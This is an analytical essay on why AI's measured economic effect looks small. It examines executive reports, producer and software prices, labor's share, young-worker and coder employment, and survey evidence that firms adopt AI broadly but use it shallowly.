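Analysts don't seem to expect a change soon. Their earnings forecasts for the Magnificent Seven have risen a lot since the US tariff announcement of April 2025, but their forecasts for the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 have barely changed, according to Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech*. Slok concludes that analysts don't expect AI to raise profits outside technology. They could believe this and still think AI is useful, as in the example above, where every firm has to adopt AI to survive at the new price but keeps almost none of the benefit.

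### What executives report

Executives can in principle separate AI's effect from everything else going on at their company, but what they report depends heavily on who is asking.

Executives sound optimistic about AI on earnings calls, where they speak to investors. The study behind the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covers nearly 490,000 calls by 5,198 listed US companies between 2000 and 2025, and uses an AI model to tag sentences about productivity and AI. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI's share of the productivity discussion rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to roughly 15% by the end of 2025. Executives said productivity was rising in 95% of the cases where they described AI's effect, compared with 75% when they discussed other causes.

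But about 95% of the sentences on AI and productivity were about future gains. If 15% of productivity comments involve AI and 5% of those describe gains already made, less than 1% of all productivity comments describe past gains from AI.

The share about the future has also stayed about the same since 2023. If the companies that were optimistic in 2023 had needed only two years to get results, more of them should have been describing those results by 2025. This is evidence against a short lag, though new adopters keep adding promises to the total, which could hide some of the older ones coming true. A rise in the 5% would be good evidence that the gains are arriving.

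Aakash Kalyani, one of the economists who ran the study, trusts what companies do more than what they say. Companies that speak well of AI have also raised their investment and research spending, a link that was absent when the team first looked in 2024. The spending shows that these companies believe what they say about AI, but not that they are right. Related San Francisco Fed research finds that the extra spending is concentrated among the largest technology companies building AI infrastructure.

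Executives report much smaller effects from AI when central banks and universities survey them. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% saw no effect on productivity and more than 90% saw none on employment. The average productivity gain over three years was 0.29%. Gains were about 0.24% to 0.29% in the US, the UK and Germany, and 0.49% in Australia. British information and communications firms reported 0.8%.

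The 0.29% depends on how Yotzov and colleagues converted survey answers into numbers. Executives chose among five categories, and the researchers counted a "large" effect as 7.5%, a "small" one as 2.5% and no effect as zero. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent might well have chosen "no effect". If all of the 89% who chose that answer had gained half a percent, the true average would be about 0.7% (0.29 + 0.89 × 0.5), which is more than twice the reported figure but still small.

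The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and by about 2.3% in the US. In the UK, the expected gain rose from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year. Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives forecast their own sales and employment well, which is reassuring about the sample. But executives have had little practice at forecasting AI's effect, because a firm never finds out what its sales would have been without AI.

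Soto and colleagues note that another 2026 survey of corporate executives, by Baslandze and colleagues, also suggests that use is shallow even where adoption is broad. Shallow use would explain the small reported gains without assuming that there are hidden ones. It doesn't explain why executives use AI so little. AI may be unable to do the work or may make too many mistakes, or executives may not have got around to using it.

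The consulting firm McKinsey gets a higher number. In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. McKinsey's respondents are probably much keener on AI than the average firm, which may partly explain the difference. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey estimate that 88% of organizations use AI, compared with 69% in their own survey and 18% in the Census survey in December 2025.

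The lack of growth in the share of companies reporting some effect on profit is more informative than its level. If slow adoption explains AI's small impact, that share should rise as more companies adopt AI and early adopters gain experience. A flat share is some evidence against this explanation, but the survey question doesn't distinguish a tiny effect from a huge one, so AI could have raised profits further at companies that already reported an effect. The share could also have stayed flat because competition took gains away from some companies as others first made them.

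Self-reports can overstate or understate AI's effect. Executives have a reason to tell investors that an expensive project is working. Fortune cites a Financial Times analysis in which 374 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on earnings calls over a year, and most described its use as entirely positive. Anonymous surveys may instead understate the gains. Many of the Korean workers surveyed by Suh and Oh kept the time they saved for themselves, and executives may not notice such savings. Yotzov and colleagues ask about sales per employee, meaning the volume of sales, but an executive who thinks in dollars will miss any gain passed on to customers through lower prices.

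### Prices so far

The clearest price changes are increases for the goods AI needs. The producer price index, which tracks the prices US producers receive, rose 26.0% for semiconductors and other electronic components in the year to April 2026, a record in data going back to 1984, according to O'Trakoun's *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (2026). Computer makers' prices rose 7.8% in the year to February, also a record. Apple raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads by 17% to 25% in June because data centers had pushed up demand for memory, according to Charles Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*.

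These increases come from building AI, so they are weak evidence of how useful it is. They also make margins harder to interpret. If a retailer uses AI to cut its costs by 1% but pays that much more for computers and electricity, its margin stays flat even though AI saved it money. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, describes a scenario in which AI raises firms' costs in this way before it raises their productivity.

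Software prices have risen, even though programming is among the work AI speeds up most and cheaper programming could be expected to lower them. Application software publishers' prices rose 8.5% in the year to May, and the consumer price of software and accessories in the government's spending data rose 14.5%, the most since at least 1977. By June, another consumer index showed a 17% rise.

Part of this may be measurement error. O'Trakoun explains that the consumer spending index doesn't adjust software for quality, so it may count new AI features as a pure price increase. If a program costs 14.5% more and is 20% more useful, its true price has fallen by about 5% (1.145 ÷ 1.20 = 0.954). The category is a little over 1% of consumer spending and added about 0.15 percentage points to inflation. If better software accounts for the whole price increase, real consumer spending grew 0.15 points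 faster than the statistics show, which is about 0.1 points of GDP growth. The statistics may plausibly be missing a gain here, but it would explain only a small part of the gap between AI's achievements and its measured effect.

The price of published software is also a poor test of whether programming got cheaper. Writing the code is mostly a one-time cost, while the price of each copy depends on what customers will pay and how hard it is for them to switch. AI features add running costs too. Prices for contract programming would be a better test, because a client pays for a specific job and can ask several firms to bid.

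Highfill and Samuels find that output prices rose about 2% a year more slowly in 2022–23 in industries where AI use was relatively high. BEA also reports that those industries' costs shifted away from labor and toward capital and materials. We would expect both changes if AI were saving labor and competition were leading companies to pass the savings on, but Highfill and Samuels don't claim that AI was the cause.

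AI probably wasn't the main cause. As with the productivity results, too few firms used it at the time to explain a difference that large. A simpler explanation is that fuel and materials prices were very high in 2022, which affected law firms and software companies much less than factories and airlines.

Falling unit labor costs are another possible sign of savings. The unit labor cost is what a business pays its workers for each unit of output:

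unit labor cost = hourly pay and benefits ÷ output per hour

Unit labor costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026 while output per hour rose at a rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Hourly pay was therefore rising at about 2.9%. In manufacturing, unit labor costs rose 2.7% and productivity rose 0.3%, which implies pay growth of about 3.0%. Pay grew at nearly the same rate in manufacturing as overall, so almost all of the difference in unit labor costs came from productivity.

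Lower unit labor costs let firms cut prices or earn more. But these costs fall whenever productivity grows faster than pay, whatever the reason, and the quarterly figures are too erratic to conclude much from one quarter. A 0.7% annualized drop is a decline of less than 0.2% within the quarter.

### Comparing invoices with the official index

Price data could be a much better test if they covered what clients pay for translation, legal work or customer support, but public data of this kind are scarce. The nearest evidence is about how much work clients buy. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teutloff and colleagues, which finds that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for machine learning programming by 24%.

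A drop in demand like that can make a price index misleading. Suppose clients used to pay freelancers $100 each for 100 translations. They now do 40 of them with AI for $2 each and still pay freelancers $100 each for the other 60. The average price has fallen by 39%, to $60.80. An index that follows freelancers' rates shows no change, so statisticians who divide freelancers' revenue by it record a 40% fall in output. If the AI translations are good enough, clients still get as many usable translations as before.

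Hourly billing causes a different error. A law firm used to charge $4,000 to review a contract, billing ten hours at $400 an hour. With AI the review takes six hours, and the firm raises its rate to $450, so the bill is $2,700. The client pays about a third less, but a price index based on hourly rates shows a 12.5% increase. Adjusting the bill by that index makes real output appear to fall by 40%, even though the firm reviewed the same contract.

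To test for measurement failure, a researcher could choose a unit of work that stays the same from year to year, such as a reviewed contract or a resolved support request. The researcher would then collect invoices from many clients, include work the clients have moved to AI, check that quality hasn't changed, and compare the change in price with the official index for that service.

| Actual price | Official index | Most likely interpretation |
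|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls as much | Providers are passing on real savings, and the statistics record them |
| Falls | Flat or rising | The statistics are missing a gain |
| Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Providers have saved little or are keeping the savings |

In the third case, margins can help distinguish between the two possibilities. If providers' margins rise while prices stay flat, the savings are real, but competition hasn't yet forced providers to pass them on to customers. If both are flat, the savings are probably small, unless they are going to staff or AI suppliers.

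Prices can fall for reasons other than AI. Work may have moved to countries with lower wages, or a recession may have made providers desperate for business. Comparing services exposed to AI with similar ones that AI can't yet do, such as interpreting in person at a hospital, would remove some of these effects.

The size of the gap between official and actual prices also matters. Suppose exposed services make up 3% of output, and the official index shows their prices rising 3% a year when the prices clients pay are falling 7% a year. With that ten-point gap, statisticians would miss about 0.3 percentage points of annual output growth from those services. Much of that error would cancel out in GDP, however, because most of the buyers are other businesses.

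Serdar Ozkan, another of the St. Louis Fed economists, suggests that AI's gains may be hidden because AI makes things abundant and therefore less valuable. Invoices would help test this too, but the argument combines two situations. If a company gets the same useful report for half the price, the gain is real, and a good deflator would record it. If every company sends ten times as many marketing emails to the same customers, the extra emails are worth very little to anyone, so the gain is small and better statistics wouldn't make it bigger.

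### Why labor's share is falling

The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. The share for the full year is on track to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

The 49.6% figure and the 53.0% that BLS gives for the same quarter measure different things. The BLS figure covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed. The 49.6% is employees' pay as a share of all income, including rent from housing, which involves hardly any employees. Both measures are at record lows.

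Profit margins outside technology aren't rising, as they should be if companies were replacing workers with AI and keeping large savings. The companies whose margins have risen are mostly the ones that sell AI. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) attributes the decline in labor's share to automation. Companies that buy AI could still be replacing wages with payments to AI suppliers, which would lower labor's share and leave their own margins flat. But that would require a large rise in what ordinary companies spend on AI, and Slok describes them as increasingly unwilling to spend more.

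The decline also started long before ChatGPT. On the business measure, labor's share fell from 65% in the early 1950s to 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. It dropped in the 2000s and again after the pandemic. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) finds that the latest drop looks much like earlier ones in how it moves with the business cycle and in how much of it comes from activity shifting between parts of the economy.

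There could be several other causes. Large companies may have gained more power over prices or wages. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so as they make up more of the capital stock, a larger share of gross income goes to replacing them. The AI buildout raises that share even if nobody uses the computers well.

Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that employers are getting more work out of the same staff. The average private-sector week has stayed at about 34 hours for three years while output has grown, and Indeed questions how much of the productivity trend will last once there is no slack left. But better technology could also raise output without changing hours. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether people are working harder, which data on hours can't show.

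A fall in labor's share would be stronger evidence about AI if it were fastest in the industries that use AI most, at companies that don't sell AI, and in the years after they adopted it. If those companies' margins rose at the same time, their owners would be keeping the savings. If their prices fell instead, customers would be getting the savings, and labor's share would fall less because revenue would shrink along with the wage bill.

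## Reading hiring and employment

If AI lets a firm do the same work with fewer people, the firm may hire less. But AI can also make the firm's staff more valuable, or lower its prices and bring in more customers, and then the firm may hire more. Total employment can therefore stay flat even when productivity has risen a lot. Comparing young workers with experienced ones, or firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't, is more useful than looking at the total.

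### Why jobs can rise or fall

The effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. Suppose wages are a firm's only cost, competition passes every saving on to customers, and AI raises output per worker by 25%. The price then falls by 20% (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8), and if the elasticity is constant:

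jobs after ÷ jobs before = (output per worker after ÷ output per worker before)^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Price | Output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (inelastic) | −20% | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | −20% | +25% | No change |
| 2 (elastic) | −20% | +56% | +25% |

Productivity rises by the same 25% in all three cases. Demand for payroll processing is probably inelastic, because a company needs only so many payroll runs however cheap they get. Demand for software may be elastic. The Boston University research group TPRI (2026) argues that better and cheaper software has raised demand so much that the number of developers has grown, even though each unit of software takes less labor.

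In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) think this kind of growth is more likely in the long run, since businesses need time to develop new products. Employment could therefore fall at first and recover later, even if AI worked well all along.

A stable job total can hide a large effect, as it did for bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of their work, but the number of US tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Crane and Soto calculate that if tellers had kept their share of banking jobs, their numbers would have grown dramatically.

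AI can also affect junior and senior staff differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, model a firm where AI reduces the need for juniors by taking over simple tasks they used to do and speeding up the rest of their work, but increases that need by letting them take on some senior tasks. In US job ads, they find that firms adopting AI increasingly drop AI-exposed tasks from junior jobs, with little sign of senior tasks moving to juniors.

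### What each explanation predicts

These predictions are for occupations with high AI exposure and assume inelastic demand. If demand is elastic, hiring could rise in any row but the first.

| Explanation | Entry-level hiring | Job openings | Separations | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | No lasting fall due to AI | May drop on high expectations, then rebound | Little change | Little change, or higher starting pay if firms rush to rehire |
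| Insufficient reliability | Falls first where errors are cheap or easy to catch | Shift toward people who can check AI's work | Little change, then a possible jump | Rises for experienced staff |
| Slow adoption | Falls firm by firm as they reorganize | More for people who install AI, later fewer for juniors | Low at first | Little change at first |
| Gains the statistics miss | Already lower relative to finished work | Already lower relative to finished work | May already be higher | Rises where staff share the gain |

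Separations, meaning people leaving or losing their jobs, may stay low even if AI is replacing workers. Suppose an insurer has 200 staff. Each year 30 juniors leave, and it normally hires 30 to replace them. If it hires only 15, it will have 185 staff a year later without dismissing anyone.

If those 185 people settle as many claims as the 200 did, output per worker has risen by 8%. But perhaps the insurer stopped hiring because it expected AI to do the work, and the AI wasn't good enough. Unsettled claims then pile up, experienced staff work overtime, and the insurer has to advertise for juniors again. Payroll records look the same in both cases until the rehiring starts, so counting settled claims is the only way to tell them apart early.

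Even rehiring is ambiguous. An insurer may rehire because AI failed or because lower prices brought in more business. Claims settled per worker will return to the pre-AI level if AI failed, but stay above it if business grew.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranks occupations by AI exposure and splits them into five groups.

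Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

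The gap comes from hiring, since separation rates fell for young workers in general, and at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Lower hiring soon affects the totals for the age group because nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 has since turned 26.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, while employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in the second. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason for a general hiring slump to follow that distinction.

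The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP update these trends every month in their *Canaries Dashboard*. At launch, it covered more than 730 occupations and 25,000 firms that had employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. According to Richardson, ADP's chief economist, young workers' jobs in highly exposed occupations were down 4.3% in June from a year earlier. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that the drop was smaller in July, at 3%, but this was still the 34th monthly decline in a row.

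In the dashboard's data, young women's employment fell 5.4% over the past year in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but it also fell 3.6% in the *least* exposed fifth. AI can't easily explain the second decline, so something else is probably hurting young women's job prospects too.

ADP's clients also don't match the whole economy, because they include too many large firms and too many exposed occupations. At those clients, young workers' employment in the most exposed group of jobs grew 13 percentage points less than in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, the difference was only 2 points, which could be chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the size of their result to the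 whole country, partly because some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the drop should be larger at firms that use it. The two main studies that test this disagree.

Hosseini and Lichtinger use résumés and job ads covering 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were 3.7% of the firms in the sample and employed about 16% of its workers. Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms until 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the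 same firm, which removes any shock that hits a whole firm equally, gives about the same result. As in the ADP data, the decline came mainly from slower hiring.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, find no such effect in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots with workplaces that don't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Total hours changed by no more than 2%, and young workers' share of jobs by no more than a third of a percentage point.

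Young workers' jobs in several of these occupations did decline in Denmark. But about 43% of workplaces encourage chatbot use, so adoption could have lowered young workers' share by at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), out of a total fall of about 0.6. Differences between workplaces that encourage chatbot use and those that don't can therefore explain at most a quarter of the decline.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A firm that recruits someone to build AI into its operations is doing more than one that tells staff they may use a chatbot, so we would expect a larger effect. American adopters are also much bigger than other firms and could have cut junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much work alone, so they provide little evidence about 2026.

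The two results could both be right if firms are changing their hiring because they expect AI to improve, rather than because they already use it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that, in that case, comparing users with non-users would understate AI's effect. For example, a Danish firm without chatbots might still decide not to train juniors for work it expects AI to take over.

The timing in the US data also suggests that firms were acting in anticipation of AI. Junior employment at adopters started to decline in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, since hiring someone and then letting them go is expensive. They add that the drop may be temporary if those firms were too optimistic about AI. But a decline that started so early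 could also have a cause unrelated to AI.

### Programmers

Programming is a good place to look for an effect because AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopted it quickly. Crane and Soto combine monthly data from the Current Population Survey, the US household survey of employment, with ratings of how much each occupation depends on programming. The group they call "coders" makes up about 3.7% of US employment.

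Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards. Some of that slowdown could have come from weak demand in the industries that employ coders. To adjust for this, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if coders had kept the same share of jobs in each industry. For example, if a software company's other staff grew by 2% while its number of coders stayed the same, the 2-point gap is specific to coders. After this adjustment, growth since ChatGPT has been about 3 percentage points a year lower than before, which adds up to roughly 500,000 missing jobs after three years.

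Occupations with little exposure to AI show no consistent slowdown when analyzed the same way, which supports the result. But when Crane and Soto make the coder group about a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates are no longer statistically significant. The timing is also unclear. The gap mainly opens in mid-2024, which is consistent with AI being the cause, but a formal test for when the trend changed gives June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release.

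Crane and Soto don't interpret the 500,000 as jobs AI destroyed. Coder employment has still grown, and many people who would have become coders found other work. They also can't tell whether coders were already getting more done or employers only expected them to.

The missing coders equal about 0.3% of US nonfarm employment. Even if the remaining coders had done all of the missing coders' work, national output per worker would be only about 0.3% higher after three years. A real effect of this size could be too small to see in the productivity figures.

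### Rival causes

ChatGPT arrived in a year when interest rates were rising, technology companies were recovering from a hiring spree, and a US tax change had made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several explanations other than AI by comparing occupations that are similar in other ways but differ in AI exposure. The table, which covers firms with records back to 2018, shows how much less employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

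| What the comparison holds fixed | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

**Interest rates** are an unlikely main cause. Construction is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed jobs more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger test this differently and find no evidence that junior jobs at AI adopters react more than those at other firms to unexpected changes in monetary policy.

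**Earlier overhiring** explains part of the decline. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment grew about 13 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points relative to the least exposed. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already excluded them by starting the comparison in November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment in the most exposed occupations below its level before the boom. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms barely changes the result, which also makes the tax change an unlikely explanation. According to the dashboard, however, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

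Job openings for coders on Indeed fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023 and have been mostly flat since. Most of that drop came before AI could write much software unaided. Crane and Soto also find that total employment in coder-heavy industries is about where it would be if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Overhiring can therefore explain why those industries slowed, but not why coders fell behind their colleagues in other jobs.

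**Offshoring and remote work** are hard to separate, because someone who can do a job from home can often do it from another country. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that must be done on site, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, which suggests that offshoring and remote work aren't the only causes. But Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job ads, find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link to AI, so the question isn't settled.

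The main regressions don't control for **immigration**. A fall in immigration would probably remove more workers from construction and cleaning than from offices, which would narrow the gap, but fewer foreign graduates could widen it in software. A shortage of young workers should push up their starting pay in exposed jobs, but pay for new hires shows no clear relationship to exposure. This is only weak evidence against a shortage, because pay adjusts slowly and the data leave out bonuses and shares.

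Immigration also affects the national benchmark. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration for the 2024 American Community Survey, and this changed each respondent's weight. Without the weights, the survey's gap between the most and least exposed jobs is about 5 points instead of 2, still well short of ADP's figure.

**Education** is the most serious alternative explanation. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so recent graduates may be less prepared than earlier ones, and exposed jobs employ more graduates than less exposed ones. Holding the college share fixed cuts the gap in half, but this may also remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed jobs still shrank while the least exposed grew, so poorly prepared graduates can't be the whole explanation.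 A fair summary is that 9 to 18 points remain to be explained by AI and any causes that nobody has controlled for.

### How far this counts against overstated capability

The young-worker result is moderate evidence that AI can do a useful part of junior office work. The gap widens through mid-2026, affects mainly the young and is largest where people hand tasks over to AI. Suppose this whole pattern had a 50% chance of appearing if AI has this ability and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5 against the explanation that AI's capability is overstated. The 20% allows for other causes that could produce the pattern, which are weaker schooling, remote work and employers who expected too much of AI.

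The studies don't measure finished work, so none of them shows that firms with fewer juniors get as much done. Firms may have cut junior hiring because they mistakenly expected AI to make up the difference. The length of the decline makes that less likely, since a firm that stopped hiring in 2023 for gains that never came should have noticed the shortage by now. But new models have come out every few months, and each one gives an optimistic manager a reason to wait longer.

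We can infer much less about senior work from this result. Experienced workers in exposed jobs have kept pace with those in other jobs, which could mean that AI makes them more productive, that it can't do what they do, or that firms haven't tried to replace them. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, so AI could be fully capable of the simpler tasks these workers do and still do much less of the economy's work than its test scores suggest.

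## Reading use of AI and spending on it

Payroll records can't show whether firms tried AI on senior work and gave up, or never tried it. Data on use and spending can help, but people often confuse four quantities: the share of firms that use AI at all, the share of workers who use it, the amount of work they do with it, and the money firms spend on it. Both shares can be high while the amount of work done with AI is close to zero, and that amount matters most for productivity.

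### Why the surveys disagree

In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of US firms used AI, according to the Census figures that Kent Applied collects. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily.

Surveys of firms and surveys of workers can report different rates of AI use and both be right. For example, three shops might have 10 workers each and no AI, while an insurer has 170 workers, of whom 106 use AI at least occasionally and 32 use it every day. A quarter of these firms use AI, but 53% of the workers do, and 16% use it daily.

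Real firms differ in the same way. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes responses to extra questions about AI that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. If that ratio still holds, the 25% of firms that now use AI employ about 44% of workers.

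That is still below 53%, partly because the two surveys count different things. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, while Gallup counts someone who used AI three times in a year. Workers also use AI on their own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers used it for their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out that surveys can also undercount use because some workers don't know that their software contains AI.

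Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts the customers that pay for an AI product each month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of customers did so in October. The measure covers only firms that use Ramp, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as covering "all businesses". The table adds a survey of workers, reported in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, reported by TechInformed.

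| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, October 2026 | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | 57% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
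| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% |

Changes in survey wording can also look like changes in use. In September 2025, about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and by February about 30% said yes, according to Willison. In October 2026 an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of all firms reporting use fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so this second change seems to have had little effect.

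A bigger worry is that only about 10% of firms responded during the months Bonney and colleagues study. If 22% of firms use AI and those firms are a fifth more likely than others to respond, 25% of respondents would be AI users.

### Trials, jumps and steady deepening

If AI's capability is overstated, firms should try it, find that it can't do the work, and cancel. Total adoption could keep rising for a while as new firms start trials, but the firms that started earliest should be cancelling.

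If unreliability is the obstacle, we would expect people to use AI for drafts and suggestions while doing most of the work themselves. We would also expect them to start delegating a kind of work soon after the release of a model reliable enough to do it.

If slow adoption explains the small impact, firms should use AI more deeply the longer they have had it, even in months when no better model comes out. If the statistics are missing large gains, many firms should already be using AI heavily and renewing their contracts, with no matching rise in recorded output.

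### Broad but shallow use

AI adoption varies with firm size but does not rise steadily with it. Willison's averages to early October are 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 33.5% for those with 100 to 249. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, half or more were using AI by the start of 2026. Manufacturing, retail and wholesale lag.

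Bonney and colleagues find that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Production and distribution are among the least common. Workers mainly use generative AI for writing or editing, and 65% of firms use it for three or fewer kinds of task.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) measures depth more directly. Respondents give their occupation, see its ten most important tasks, and say which of these they do and which they regularly use generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it. But no task has more than 70% of workers using it, and fewer than 3% of tasks have at least half of workers using it.

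For roughly 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of workers use AI but more than half don't. This is useful evidence because all these workers have access to similar models, and hardly anyone would regularly use AI for a task it couldn't do at all. If we give this pattern a 70% chance under slow adoption and a 35% chance if capability is overstated, it favors slow adoption over overstated capability by a factor of 2.

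Workers also differ consistently in their use of AI. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the individual worker together explain 44%. People with more experience of AI use it for more tasks. Bick and colleagues interpret this as learning, in which people work out how to use AI for one obvious purpose and then try it on others.

Early users may differ from newer ones for reasons other than learning. They may be the people with the most use for AI, in which case later users won't catch up. Some people also tick more boxes than others on any survey. Following the same workers for two years would test learning better than comparing new users with early ones.

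Some of the gaps look more like a reliability problem. Bick and colleagues predict from ratings of what language models can do that 28% of workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance would use AI for it, but only 8% do. For prescribing medical treatments, the figures are 26% and 5%. Yet among workers who research laws and precedents, 50% use AI for it, compared with a predicted 28%. Mistakes can be serious in all three tasks, but a lawyer can look up a case that AI cites before relying on it. Liability and privacy rules could also explain some of these gaps.

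Firms' plans provide a little more evidence for slow adoption. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had reached about that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Around the start of 2026, firms' answers implied that adoption would reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.8% in late July. If new releases had surprised many firms into using AI, adoption would probably have exceeded their plans. But these figures only cover whether firms use AI at all, not how much work they give it.

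### From assistance to delegation

Firms still rarely delegated tasks to AI at the start of 2026. Two thirds of the firms using AI said they used it only to help with tasks, and 71% of those that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, checks when businesses use AI for signs that they are delegating work to it. AI companies bill many business customers by the token, a fragment of a word, so Ramp can see when its customers use AI. Agents that work around the clock should keep using tokens on Sundays, but Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

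This is decent evidence against fully automated software teams, but weaker evidence against delegation, because an employee can hand over a long task on a weekday and do something else until it is finished. One reader of Kharazian's post objected that customers also send most of their questions on weekdays, so even an agent that answered them without human help would get little use on Sundays.

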